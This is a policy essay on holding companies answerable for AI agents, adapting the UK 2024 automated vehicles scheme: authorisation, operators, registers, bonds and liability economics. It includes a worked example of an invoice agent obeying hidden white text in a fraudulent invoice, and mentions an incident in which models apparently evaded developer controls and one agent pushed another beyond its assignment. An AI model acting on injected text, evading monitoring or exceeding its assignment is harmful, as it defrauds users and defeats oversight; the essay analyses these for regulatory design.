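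American legislators have so far drafted a wider exemption. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* describes the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on 23 July. It would require large developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models if the Secretary of Homeland Security orders it, and to report serious events such as a loss of control, but only if these happened "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Lieu and Moran cited the Hugging Face incident as a reason for the bill, but OpenAI might not have had to report it under this wording.

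## Could an authorised entity and a licensed operator work for AI agents

Most rules that apply to an AI agent at work fall on the firm that uses it. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) argued in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that such rules assume the firm knows the risks of its own activity and can control them. With agents, several companies along a supply chain share that knowledge and control. For example, a bank knows what it wants from an agent but may not know where the underlying model tends to fail, while the developer knows about those failures but not what the bank will ask the model to do.

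Regulators have not accepted autonomy as an excuse. Reed and colleagues describe how a scoring system at the Dutch tax authority marked thousands of benefit claimants from minorities as suspected fraudsters. The data protection regulator rejected the authority's argument that no human had decided to discriminate. This settles who must answer for an agent, but does not help a user foresee what the agent will do or stop it in time.

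The vehicle scheme offers a way to bring in companies that can answer for AI agents. *Relational Archetypes* (Lorente, Oueslati and Staes-Polet, 2026) notes that researchers have mostly compared vehicles and agents by their levels of autonomy. The 2024 Act's two company roles, the authorised entity and the licensed operator, may be more useful to borrow because each gives a named company specific work to do.

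### Two roles for an agent

In the strongest version of the idea, the UK Parliament would ban businesses from running certain agents with no user in charge unless two companies had taken on duties for those agents. The ban would cover agents that can do serious harm, for example by moving money, but not agents that sort holiday photographs.

An authorised entity would answer for how the agent behaves. This could be the developer or an integrator, a firm that turns a developer's model into an agent for a particular job. Like an ASDE, it would have to ensure that the agent could still pass its test for as long as the authorisation lasted. A licensed operator, normally the deployer, would monitor the agent as it runs, respond to its requests for help and stop it when necessary.

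The authorisation would state which tasks the agent may do alone, which tools it may use and within what limits. It would take effect when the regulator entered it in a public register, as with vehicles. The register should name both companies, so that anyone who receives an alarming email from an agent knows whom to call. Companies do not always decide on their own who is responsible. Reed and colleagues report that Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, found that many online platforms had failed to identify clearly who was responsible for their risk assessments.

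### An agent that pays invoices

Suppose a software firm uses a large developer's model to build an agent that pays small businesses' invoices. A bookkeeping company runs the agent overnight for 600 customers. The software firm applies to be the authorised entity, and the bookkeeping company applies for an operator's licence.

The application describes a narrow job. The agent may match an invoice with an order and a delivery note, then pay up to £10,000 to a supplier already on the customer's list. It may read the accounts inbox and send instructions to the bank. It may not add suppliers, change their bank details or pass work to another agent. If anything fails to match, it must hold the payment until morning, the closest equivalent to a self-driving vehicle stopping safely at the roadside.

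Examiners run the agent on tens of thousands of invoices, including planted duplicates, forged letterheads and hidden text that tells the agent to pay someone else. They compare its mistakes with those of competent payments clerks. They also visit the bookkeeping company to check that the night staff can follow the payments and cut off the agent's access to the bank. Both companies pass, and the regulator registers the agent.

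Four months later the developer updates its model, and the software firm adopts the new version after a quick check. That week a fraudster sends out invoices in the name of a real courier company, with a line of white text saying that the courier has changed banks. The old version ignored text like this, but the new one acts on it. The software firm had instructed the agent never to change bank details, but had not blocked it from doing so. The agent sends the fraudster £9,400 from each of 40 customers, £376,000 in all, before an employee at the bookkeeping company notices the pattern and cuts off the agent's access.

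By breakfast the regulator suspects that all 600 customers are at risk, though nobody yet knows why. With a power like section 8(3) of the 2024 Act, it could immediately suspend the authorisation, or temporarily vary it so that the agent prepares payments and a human releases them. The variation seems better, because the customers keep most of the service and a clerk becomes the user in charge of each payment. The enquiry takes nine days. The software firm adds a check outside the model that rejects any account number not on the customer's list, and the regulator restores the authorisation. It also fines the firm for adopting the update without repeating the tests. The bookkeeping company pays nothing unless its licence required it to spot the pattern sooner.

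This is a favourable example. It relies on five premises that hold for paying invoices but are much less secure for some other agents.

### Does one company control the agent?

Reed and colleagues argued that nobody in an AI supply chain has a complete picture of the system. Companies keep what they know confidential and may not realise that they have created a risk. They may also each make a reasonable choice that becomes dangerous only when combined with the others' choices. Putting all the liability on one company would make it answerable for things it could neither know about nor control.

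An ASDE also depends on a long supply chain and must get what it needs by contract, but the software firm may have little power over a developer many times its size.

Reed and colleagues proposed two remedies, one of which works through contracts. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial firms, requires firms that outsource important work to make the supplier promise to disclose developments that could affect its performance, cooperate with the regulator and give access to data and premises. IT suppliers responded by offering special terms to financial firms. Under a similar rule for agents, a regulator could refuse to authorise any integrator whose developer had not promised notice of model updates. Developers may resist, since they cannot easily predict what their agents will do, but a rule that applies to every integrator is harder to refuse than a request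 from one small customer.

The other remedy brings suppliers directly under regulation. Under the Critical Third Parties regime, the Treasury can designate a supplier whose failure could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. The supplier must then assess itself every year and rehearse its response to incidents. Reed and colleagues expected the designation of major AI providers by the end of 2026. They warned that foreign governments might object and that regulators might lack the expertise to interpret what suppliers tell them. The regime also aims mainly to prevent disruption, so its designers may not have had in mind a model that keeps running but pays the wrong people.

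Customers complicate authorisation further by adding their own instructions, documents and tools to an agent. When an authorisation covers a whole type of vehicle, section 3(3) of the 2024 Act requires the type to be described so that the safety assessment applies equally to every vehicle in it. An agent's authorisation could likewise list what customers may change, such as a payment limit, and treat any other change as creating a different, unauthorised agent.

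Open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, make the scheme easier to apply to integrators, because an integrator can keep a fixed copy that the developer cannot change. They make it harder to apply to someone who modifies a model and runs it on a rented server, because that person has no reason to apply for authorisation or a licence. By contrast, someone who modifies a car has to drive it on a road, where the police can stop it.

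### Can anyone test it in advance?

Cars usually stay on roads, as *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) pointed out, so a test limited to particular places and circumstances suits them. An AI agent's user sets the goal, but the software works out the means, which may include tools and other agents that no examiner thought of. Reed and colleagues add that an agent's behaviour can drift as it works, and that one failure may reveal little about whether it will recur.

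The best answer is to limit the circumstances in which an agent can act until test results are informative. Reed and colleagues argued that a policy of reviewing an agent's decisions is not enough, and that technical limits must keep the agent within the range its user expects. If the bank's system rejects unlisted account numbers, examiners do not have to predict every argument a fraudster might put to the model.

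Software is also much cheaper to test than a car. If an agent makes no mistakes on 30,000 randomly chosen invoices, examiners can be 95% confident that its true error rate is below about one in 10,000. At that rate, an agent that pays 50,000 invoices a month could still make five wrong payments monthly. The calculation also assumes that future invoices will resemble the test ones, and fraudsters have an incentive to send invoices that don't. The authorised entity would therefore have to keep testing the agent against new kinds of fraud after it went into service.

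None of this helps much with a general assistant, because examiners could test it on particular tasks, such as booking a flight or negotiating a lease, but not on everything its owner might ask it to do.

### What replaces the careful driver?

Reed and colleagues took the Act's careful and competent human driver as a model and suggested that an agent should perform at least as well as a human would in the same situation. Experienced clerks could then judge the invoice agent, as doctors give evidence about other doctors. Where objective measures exist, as in reading medical scans, regulators could use those instead. Users would accept the risk of a rogue agent much as they already accept that of a rogue employee.

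Some scholars think this standard is too low. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, report a proposal to call an AI system's behaviour unreasonable if it causes injury more often than the average for all actors, human and AI, doing the same kind of work. Suppose clerks make eight wrong payments per 10,000, existing agents make two, and the agents handle three-quarters of all invoices. The combined rate is 3.5 per 10,000, so a new agent that made five would do better than the clerks but still fail. The proposed standard would tighten as agents improved, which is good for the public but difficult for a company that has to design a product today.

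Both standards count mistakes one at a time. A clerk who misreads an invoice harms one business, but a flaw in the agent could affect all 600 customers on the same night. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) warns that scale can also make innocent behaviour harmful. It is careful for a clerk to email a supplier to query a bill, but if thousands of agents email the same small supplier within a minute, they could leave it unable to operate. The standard for an agent therefore needs a limit on how much harm one fault can do at once, as well as an average error rate.

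### Does law-following AI supply the legal half?

A self-driving vehicle must travel legally as well as safely. The nearest equivalent for agents is a proposal in *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025), which argues that the law should require designers to build agents that refuse to break a broad set of laws, even on the orders of the people they work for. Its main concern is high-stakes settings such as government, where an official's obedient agents might carry out orders that human staff would refuse.

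O'Keefe and colleagues argued that current models can already read and reason about statutes and court decisions, whereas earlier scholars tended to assume that programmers would have to translate each law into code. They preferred to limit agents by law rather than by a developer's own values, because elected legislatures make law, people largely agree on where to find it, and courts settle disputes about its meaning.

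Suppose a customer tells the invoice agent to pay a company under sanctions and record the payment as stationery. A law-following agent would refuse, whereas one that only did what its user wanted would comply. Similarly, a self-driving taxi should keep to the speed limit even when its passenger is late.

*The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), by O'Keefe and colleagues, proposes placing legal duties on AI agents themselves. It traces this idea to the law of agency, which assumes that a human agent has an independent duty to obey the law and remains accountable for breaking it. Software can be designed to obey the law but cannot pay a fine, so an authorised entity would pay instead. The proposal also includes possible duties on those who develop, possess, deploy or use agents, such as strict liability for anyone who deploys one that is not law-following. A ban on knowingly possessing such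 an agent would cover someone running a modified model on a rented server, though enforcing it would depend on finding the server.

The proposal covers much of what a legal test would assess but doesn't set a threshold for passing. A vehicle needs only an "acceptably low risk" of breaking traffic law, and O'Keefe and colleagues likewise expected law-following agents to break the law occasionally. Scholars at the workshop also worried that automatic compliance could give force to rarely enforced rules in ways that legislators never intended.

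The Act's definition of a traffic infraction would also need rewriting, because it leaves out offences that depend on intent. For an agent that handles money, this would exclude fraud, the most obvious concern. The rules for agents would have to define offences by conduct rather than intent, such as sending false information to obtain a payment.

Examiners should also take care to test whether an agent follows the rules, rather than whether it knows them. According to the workshop report, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B in law school exams in 2022, and its o3 model earned several A+ grades in 2025, but such grades don't show whether a model would follow the law. In a useful test, examiners would put the agent under pressure like that in the Hugging Face incident, where one agent urged another past the limits of its assignment, and watch what it does.

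### Can anyone stop it?

A regulator can suspend a taxi fleet because the taxis are easy to find. An agent can be harder to find because it may run in many copies or have started other agents, and Reed and colleagues warn that training may reward strategies for evading monitoring and controls. The operator should therefore be able to stop an agent without its cooperation, as the bookkeeping company can by ending the invoice agent's access at the bank.

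An agent also needs a safe way to stop. If the invoice agent has marked 300 invoices as paid but sent only 180 payments, switching it off leaves 120 suppliers unpaid and the records wrong. An agent's authorisation should therefore specify how it finishes or reverses work in progress.

An agent could also send thousands of payments before anyone at the company opened a notice. The Act requires each ASDE to keep an electronic address open for notices, and a notice generally counts as received once someone at the company could view it. If banks automatically checked the public register before accepting each batch of payments, a suspension could take effect within seconds.

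Reed and colleagues would also replace occasional reviews with live supervision. Human reviewers would have real-time access to logs and test results, clear ways to raise problems and possibly the power to suspend an agent. This would need a great deal of automation. They cite the 2026 Mills Review for the FCA, which recommended that the regulator build a supervisory system that uses AI agents. The proposal makes sense given the volume of data, but someone would also have to answer for the regulator's agents.

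### Can anyone see the harm and trace it?

Some harms caused by AI agents are harder to notice than a car crash, which leaves damage and usually witnesses, or a missing £9,400, which the bank has a record of. If an agent screening job applicants unfairly rejects people over 50, each applicant sees one polite rejection, and only someone who can compare thousands of decisions will notice the pattern. Interface drew attention to harms like these, which cause no physical damage or appear only at scale. It added that people may not even know they are dealing with an agent.

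Interface proposed compulsory logs and identifiers that mark an action as an agent's work. The logs should record what the agent received and did, because a model's explanation of its own reasoning may be plausible but false, as Reed and colleagues caution. They also point out that careful monitoring creates evidence against the company doing it, which gives companies a reason not to monitor. A due diligence rule like the one in the British information offences would weaken that incentive.

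Some harm has no single source. Agents at competing firms, trained on similar data, may settle on the same strategy without communicating. Reed and colleagues suggest that in financial markets this could produce sudden herd movements that threaten the whole system. Each authorised entity could still show that its own agent had behaved acceptably, so the regulator would need to monitor the whole market, and perhaps have the power to limit how many firms rely on the same model.

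### Robots and other machines with bodies

Perlo and colleagues wrote about embodied AI, meaning systems such as delivery or care robots that perceive and act in the physical world. They called the Act's ASDE and no-user-in-charge operator "helpful precedents" for other highly autonomous machines, and urged policymakers to define similar roles. They also described the ASDE and the operator as standing in for the driver, which, like Interface's account, overstates their legal liability.

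They would also require certification before a robot goes into use, with documents stating where it may operate and what its maker has done to keep it safe. The requirements would depend on the risk, so a toy would face easier tests than a driverless limousine. Each robot would carry a "black box" to record its sensor data, and if possible its reasoning, in the minutes before an accident.

Robots suit the vehicle model better than most software. They exist in one place, a person can usually see the harm they do, and their makers can build in a physical off-switch. But Perlo and colleagues admitted that governments could introduce the two roles more easily for cars because they had regulated motoring for decades. A robot that helps an elderly man wash has no equivalent of the driving test or the Highway Code, and it works in a private home, where police will not see its mistakes. It is also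 unclear which public body would be in charge, and laboratories that check locks and materials are not equipped to assess a robot's decisions.

### Suspicion or proof

British ministers will be able to suspend a vehicle's authorisation on suspicion of a single traffic infraction, without going to court first.

A draft American bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress in 2026 would set a very different threshold for blocking AI models. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's controls. Independent evaluators, whom the developers could pay, would report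 any such risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. A judge in Washington would then decide whether to halt the model, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026).

The invoice agent's £376,000 error would fall far below this threshold. The Hugging Face intrusion involved both a cyberattack and models that had evaded their developer's controls, but the government might have struggled to show that damage on the required scale was imminent.

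Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that Anthropic's draft AI safety bill could make it legally harder than it is today to keep a dangerous model off the market. Anthropic defended the draft as "sensible policies" but promised to revise it after the criticism, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

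A higher threshold makes some sense when the target is a whole model, because blocking one could disable thousands of unrelated businesses overnight, and a judge offers some protection against a minister who simply dislikes the company. But the bill would require proof when it is hardest to get. It took nine days to discover why the invoice agent had failed, and a government that had to prove its case first would have left the agent running in the meantime. Waiting would be much more dangerous if the suspected fault could help someone release a pathogen.

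Authorisation by task avoids much of this conflict, because the regulator can stop one agent from paying invoices without suspending the model it runs on. Suspicion should be enough for such a narrow order. For a whole model, a fair compromise would let the government impose a short suspension on reasonable suspicion, with a court hearing within days and a fixed expiry date. The British power would also benefit from a time limit.

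### Which agents fit

The table applies the five premises to six kinds of agent. The answers are rough, and a good integrator could improve some of them.

| Kind of agent | One company controls it | Testable in advance | Clear standard | Can be stopped | Harm traceable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice agent run by an operator | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Warehouse robot | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Yes |
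| Agent that screens job applicants | Yes | Yes | Disputed | Yes | Only in bulk |
| Coding agent with access to live systems | Partly | Partly | Partly | Usually | Usually |
| General personal assistant | Partly | No | No | Usually | Partly |
| Modified open-weight model run privately | No | No | No | Rarely | Rarely |

The vehicle model fits agents that do a defined job on a company's own systems, especially where people have done the same job long enough to agree on what counts as doing it competently. Examples are paying invoices, issuing refunds and moving stock around a warehouse. The applicant-screening agent could fit too, if the operator had to publish figures that let outsiders check for discrimination.

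This scheme does not fit a general assistant as a whole, but it might fit some of its functions. One car can have separately authorised features. Similarly, a regulator could authorise an assistant to pay household bills without asking its owner, but require the owner to approve any other spending or any contract. A coding agent could be free to edit a test copy of a website but need a person's approval before any change reaches customers.

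The model fails for a privately run agent because nobody has applied for authorisation and no operator is monitoring it. A licensing scheme might push some users towards such agents if authorised ones became expensive or refused too many tasks. The scheme also offers little protection against a developer's unreleased prototype, which has no stated task to authorise and may be under test because nobody knows what it can do. Rules for prototypes should focus on containment, as with a car on a closed test track.

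## Other ways to make someone answer for an AI agent

A licensing scheme depends on companies coming forward, which fraudsters won't do. Lawyers and researchers have proposed other ways to make someone answer for an AI agent. Some use roles that companies already have in law, some rely on a register of agents, and some would let a victim sue the agent itself or a company it runs. These proposals differ in who pays the victim, who can stop the agent, and what happens if nobody registers it.

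### Roles the law already assigns

The EU AI Act gives companies duties according to what they do. A provider develops an AI system or sells it under its own name. A "deployer" is the organisation that uses the system, which in the case of the undersold clock would be the auction house, not the firm that supplied the agent. Reed and colleagues list five duties for organisations that use high-risk systems under Article 26: follow the developer's instructions, keep competent humans in oversight, check the quality of input data, monitor the system and keep its logs, and suspend it if risks emerge. Most of these are duties of care, but Reed and colleagues regard the duty to suspend as absolute.

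An employer whose screening agent seems to reject everyone over 50 would therefore have to switch it off. But this duty covers only the Act's high-risk uses, which include recruitment but not selling clocks or ordering cream, so it would not apply to many everyday agents. Fines under the Act go to public funds, so victims would have to seek compensation under a different law.

That law may be the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024). It imposes strict liability on manufacturers, and its recitals treat the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. It covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*. A substantial modification or update after that date may also bring an older agent within scope, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

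The losses that victims can recover under the directive include psychological harm and property damage of any amount, according to Inside Privacy. But the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* describes the directive as covering damage to natural persons, so if a coding agent deletes a company's customer records, the company has to rely on its contract or on negligence. The directive probably doesn't cover money lost to a deception, because that is neither an injury nor damaged property.

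In January 2026, Singapore's government launched guidance specifically for agents, the Infocomm Media Development Authority's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* (2026) explains that compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. The framework advises organisations to give each agent a unique identity, tie it to a person, a department or a supervising agent, and keep all the identities in one central system. Tying an agent to a supervising agent helps only if somebody has tied the supervising agent to a human. Employees should not be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves.

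IMDA also wants organisations to plan how they will take a malfunctioning agent offline, and to prefer limits built into the system over instructions in a prompt. The software firm behind the invoice agent learned the same lesson after the fraud. If a supplier's contract leaves gaps in security or performance, the organisation should reconsider whether the deployment is worth the risk. A small business can seldom renegotiate with a large developer, but it may be able to copy the drug company MSD, one of IMDA's case studies. By default, MSD confines the agents in its suppliers' software to that software, so they cannot act freely across its other systems. These measures do not help a stranger identify an agent's owner, because each organisation keeps its own list.

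### A named manager

British financial regulation makes individuals answerable as well as firms. Under the Senior Managers Regime, a firm assigns each key area of its business to an FCA-approved manager and records the manager's duties in a formal statement. The manager must take "reasonable steps" to prevent breaches of the rules in that area. Mills (2026) argued in *The Mills Review* that this personal accountability could discourage firms from treating fines as an expense of rapid growth. No firm that took part in the review wanted to change this accountability model.

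Mills assessed the regime using the same five user roles as Feng and colleagues. The regime works well while a human operates the AI, collaborates with it or takes its advice. Oversight becomes harder when the human only approves the AI's actions, and harder still when the human only observes. Mills warned of a potential gap in which the regulator cannot identify who was in fact responsible, or the responsible person cannot meaningfully control the AI.

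A head of lending might be responsible for an agent that makes 50,000 decisions a month with a model that another company keeps updating. If something goes wrong, the regulator knows whom to call because the manager's name is on the statement, but it is much less clear what the manager should have done differently. Mills recommended that the FCA clarify what counts as reasonable steps, and A&O Shearman, in *Report issued by the Mills Review* (2026), expected a publication on good and poor practice later in the year. Useful guidance would specify what a manager needs to see, such as fresh test results after each model update, and when to switch the agent off. Without it, the manager could become another moral crumple zone, blamed for failures they had little control over.

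The regime also depends on the agent belonging to an authorised firm. A business that provides regulated financial services without authorisation breaks the law, but a general-purpose assistant that helps people choose a pension may fall outside the rules. In Mills's research, about 26% of people trusted such tools for financial advice, and few realised that formal routes to redress would not apply.

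Mills recommended that the FCA lead work on a framework for agents that act on customers' behalf, covering identity, liability and mandates that customers can limit and revoke. Mills preferred to do this through Open Finance, the FCA's programme for sharing customers' financial data, but acknowledged that it might develop more slowly than the agents.

### Number plates for agents

Someone who wants to sue a company can find an address for legal papers in the company register, without tracking down the shareholders. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, proposed a similar public register that would link each AI agent to a human or business. A victim could use the register to find out where to send a claim, but legislators would decide separately whether to make the user or the developer strictly liable.

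Hadfield would enforce registration by requiring anyone who does business with an agent to check that it is registered, much as employers must check that a new hire may legally work. An unregistered agent would then struggle to find a bank or supplier willing to risk a penalty by dealing with it. If the government revoked an agent's registration, the same checks would prevent it from earning or spending much money, though the software might keep running.

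In August 2026 Hadfield helped host a workshop of 25 specialists who designed a less demanding system. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) described it in the online publication AI Frontiers. Each agent would register with a third party and receive a "pairwise pseudonymous identifier", which ties it to a legal person without revealing who that is. The registry could trace the identifier to that person, much as a number plate can be traced to a car's owner. A separate profile would record which models the agent uses, what it is allowed to do and whom it acts for. A neutral body could hold the sensitive details and release them through legal process if the agent caused harm.

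Some existing login systems use "pairwise" identifiers, which means that each counterparty sees a different identifier for the same user. If agent registries worked in the same way, they would protect people with good reasons for privacy, such as someone whose agent is booking an appointment at a clinic. Fraud may also be harder to spot, because two victims could not tell from their identifiers that they had dealt with the same agent. The registry would have to look for patterns in complaints.

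The more important difference is that checking would be optional in the workshop's system. That system could start sooner because it needs no new law, but a fraudster's agent could deal with people who don't ask for an identifier. Hadfield had already observed that private schemes can govern only their own members and the parties to a transaction, and that protecting third parties would require public registration. Compulsory checks are the better choice for banks, hosting companies and large marketplaces, which can automate them, but would be unreasonable for a pensioner answering an advertisement. Hadfield and colleagues also want stricter identification for riskier activities, including opening a bank account and renting AI chips.

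Any register will have to handle agents that split, multiply and merge. Hadfield and colleagues want a system that works for agents that last 20 milliseconds as well as those that last 20 years. The travel company's booking agent, with its 20 sub-agents, would need either 21 identifiers or one that covers them all.

### Bonds and automatic checks

Registration helps a victim find someone to sue, but that person may have no money. *Agents, Inc* (Werbach, 2026) proposes a register with three tiers. Basic registration gives an agent an identifier. Standard registration gives it a defined legal status and some legal protections, to encourage owners to sign up. Full registration requires a dispute-resolution contract that both people and software can read, and a surety bond, which is a guarantor's promise to pay claims up to a fixed sum.

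Werbach took the incentive to register agents from company law. Owners who registered would get limited liability, but courts could hold them personally liable if they abused it. The register would also give insurers the information they need to cover agents, so Werbach expected the system to sustain itself without government mandates.

It is hard to decide how large the bond should be. If the invoice agent had carried a £50,000 bond, the 40 customers who lost a total of £376,000 would have recovered about 13p in the pound. That would be tolerable if they could claim the rest from the software firm, but not if registration had capped the firm's liability at £50,000. Owners should therefore get limited liability only if the bond or insurance matches the harm the agent could do before anyone stopped it. A guarantor with that much at stake would also have a reason to inspect the agent before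 backing it.

In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) proposed building legal checks into the agent's work. They argued that current technical protocols can show that an agent exists and has permission to use a system, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly authorized it. In their design, a registry ties each agent to one or more identified legal persons. The agent also carries a machine-readable legal document, which can include the law in force at the time of each act. Software checks the agent's conduct against this document as the agent runs. Revoking the agent's authority works as a "legal kill switch".

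These checks suit clear rules, such as a ban on paying unlisted accounts, but judging whether a sales message was misleading would be much harder to do with software. Blycha and colleagues list participants outside the framework as one of its limits, and warn that unregistered agents that can copy themselves could contribute to broad economic instability.

### Suing the agent or its company

Some proposals would give the victim a new defendant, an AI-directed company, which humans own and software runs. Hadfield and colleagues reported in August that Argentina's Congress was considering a bill for such companies from President Javier Milei, and that a similar proposal had appeared in Delaware in July. Others would go further and make the AI system itself a legal person.

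*Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (Brensing, 2026) recounts legal scholar Shawn Bayern's 2016 argument that an autonomous system could in theory set up an American limited liability company, because the rules did not expressly require a human. Lynn LoPucki replied in 2017 that such companies would help people evade responsibility and hide illegal activity. Brensing's proposal tries to meet that objection by placing the AI-run company inside a human-controlled holding company, which would bear ultimate liability. A pilot using EU limited companies is in development.

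The best reason to make an agent or its company a defendant is that either could hold a fund to pay claims. Hadfield and Andrew Koh argued in 2025 that an agent with legal personality would need assets in its own name that a court could seize. Hadfield later added that insurance could serve the same purpose.

Roman slave law provides a precedent. Enslaved people were not legal persons, but a master could give one a fund, called a *peculium*, to trade with. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) explains that creditors could recover the full debt from a master who had ordered the transaction, but no more than the fund was worth if the transaction was only part of managing it. A modern version might pay for an AI agent's mistakes from the agent's fund but make the owner pay in full for anything the owner ordered.

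The main objection is that the fund could shield the agent's owner from its debts. An owner could put £1,000 into an agent, tell it to borrow and trade, and withdraw the profits as they arrived. If the trades failed, the creditors would share whatever remained of the £1,000. Prison would not deter the agent, and a fine would deter only the people whose money was in the fund. It is also unclear whether 1,000 copies of an agent would share one fund or need 1,000.

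Hadfield and colleagues accepted that people could use an AI agent's legal personality to avoid liability, and that existing law might be enough without it. Mukherjee and Chang opposed legal personality for agents. They would use the agent's goals, its ability to predict consequences and its safeguards as evidence of what the humans behind it did wrong, and then work out how the developer, deployer and user each contributed. Idaho and Utah have passed laws against AI personhood. The useful part of legal personality is a fund for paying claims, which a bond or compulsory insurance can provide without making the agent a legal person.

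### A fraud with no owner to be found

Suppose an agent advertises a cottage in Brittany on a booking website. Ten people each pay a €4,000 deposit, and one of them arrives to find that the family living there has never let the house to anyone. Whoever set up the agent told it to make money from holiday lettings, gave a false name and then disappeared, but the agent is still taking bookings. Brensing cites researchers who call a system like this, whose principal has vanished, an "orphan AI".

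**Existing EU rules.** The missing owner is the deployer under the AI Act. Article 26 requires deployers to suspend an agent only if its use is high-risk, and holiday letting is not, so the duty would not apply even if someone found the owner. The teacher may be able to identify the firm that built the agent. That firm counts as a manufacturer under the Product Liability Directive, but the directive probably does not cover her lost deposit. She can ask her bank for a refund or try to prove that the firm or the website was negligent. The website can remove the advertisement and the hosting company can shut down the server once somebody tells them what is happening.

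**Compulsory registration with a bond** would compensate victims without anyone having to find the owner. If the agent had a €20,000 bond, the guarantor would pay the ten victims €2,000 each. The registry could also revoke the registration, and every bank and website that checked it would stop dealing with the agent. But the registry would have to verify owners' identities, or owners could register under false names. If the agent had never registered, there would be no bond, but the law could make the website repay the victims for breaking its duty to check, which would give websites a strong reason to do so.

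**A company or legal personality for the agent.** The teacher could sue the agent or its company, and a court could freeze its bank account. With €30,000 in the account, each victim would get €3,000. If the owner had emptied it before disappearing, they would get nothing, and a court that looked for the owner behind the company would find the same false name. Brensing's holding company would give them a second defendant, provided it had real people and money behind it. Dissolving the company would not switch off the server. If nobody had registered the agent as a company or a legal person, the teacher could rely only on the existing rules.

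The bond is the most reliable of these remedies for the teacher because a solvent guarantor promised the money before the fraud began, but it covers only half of her loss.

### What could be combined with licensing

| Approach | Who pays the victim | Who can stop the agent | If nobody registers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and product liability | Manufacturer, for some kinds of harm | User, provider or authorities | Legal duties still apply |
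| Singapore's guidance | Whoever is liable under ordinary law | The organisation using it | No penalty under the guidance |
| Named senior managers | Usually the firm | The firm, or the FCA through the firm | An unauthorised firm breaks the law |
| Register with compulsory checks | Whoever the law makes liable | Registry, by revoking registration | Businesses must refuse to deal with it |
| Optional identifiers | Whoever the registry can trace | Businesses that choose to check | The owner may be untraceable |
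| Registration with a bond | Guarantor, up to the bond | Registry and businesses that check | No bond and no limited liability |
| AI-directed company or legal personality | The company or agent, from its own assets | Courts, mainly by freezing its money | No new defendant |

A register is easiest to combine with licensing, because a licensing scheme needs one anyway. Agents that deal with strangers but are not dangerous enough to need a licence would need only a register entry linking them to a verified person. Banks and marketplaces could check licensed and unlicensed agents in the same way.

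A bond could be part of the financial test for a licence. A regulator could require a larger bond for an agent that moves £10,000 at a time than for one that issues £20 refunds, and could let the company replace the bond with insurance. The operator could also name a senior manager with the authority and information needed to switch the agent off. IMDA's advice on identities, permissions and shutdown procedures would be easy to turn into licence conditions. Product liability can still apply, because a regulator's approval is no reason to leave an injured person without compensation.

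Legal personality is harder to combine with licensing, because an agent with a small fund is a poor substitute for a competent and solvent authorised entity. An AI-directed company could perhaps hold a licence if a human-controlled parent accepted full liability and met the tests of repute, competence and finances.

Even a good register will miss some agents. A fund like the Motor Insurers' Bureau, financed by a levy on authorised entities and licensed operators, could repay the teacher when the owner of an uninsured agent has vanished and there is no bond. Honest companies would object to paying for other people's frauds, but they would benefit if the public felt safe dealing with agents.

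## How answerability changes a developer's reasons to align its agents

An industry levy could repay the teacher who lost her deposit, but if every developer paid the same levy, none would gain by building safer agents. Making a company answerable improves its agents' alignment only if the company has enough to lose and alignment work makes that loss less likely.

Economists treat this as a choice about how much to spend on precautions. A developer that cares only about money chooses the spending x that makes this total as small as possible:

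x + q · p(x) · min(H, A)

Here p(x) is the chance of a harmful incident, which falls as spending x rises. H is the size of the harm, A is the value of the assets the developer could lose, and q is the chance that someone makes it pay. The developer can be made to pay at most min(H, A), the smaller of H and A, because nobody can collect money that a company doesn't have. The public bears the whole harm, so society should want to minimise x + p(x) · H.

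### Too little to lose

Suppose a developer sells an agent that installs software updates for power companies. Each year the agent has a 2% chance of causing £1bn of damage to homes and businesses. Spending £5m a year on alignment and testing would cut that chance to 0.5%. Expected harm would fall from £20m a year to £5m, so the work would save the public three times what it cost.

A developer with assets of £1bn would spend the £5m if it were certain to pay for the damage. A developer with £200m would not, because its expected loss would fall only from £4m to £1m, and saving £3m does not justify spending £5m. It could make this choice without being malicious or misjudging the risk.

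This is the judgment-proof problem, which the Harvard legal economist Steven Shavell analysed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A company treats any liability larger than its assets as equal to them. It therefore takes too little care and takes up activities that it should avoid. If the update agent earned £8m a year before these costs, the £200m developer would sell it without the extra work and expect a net gain of £4m. The public would lose, because precautions and expected harm would total £10m a year even with the extra work.

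If victims always succeed (q = 1), a developer needs at least £333m at stake before the £5m is worth spending. If they succeed only half the time, the threshold doubles to £667m. If they succeed less than a third of the time, no developer would spend the money, however rich. Raising q can therefore matter as much as finding a defendant with money. Compulsory logs, a public register and a company named in advance would raise q by making it easier to find a defendant and prove a claim.

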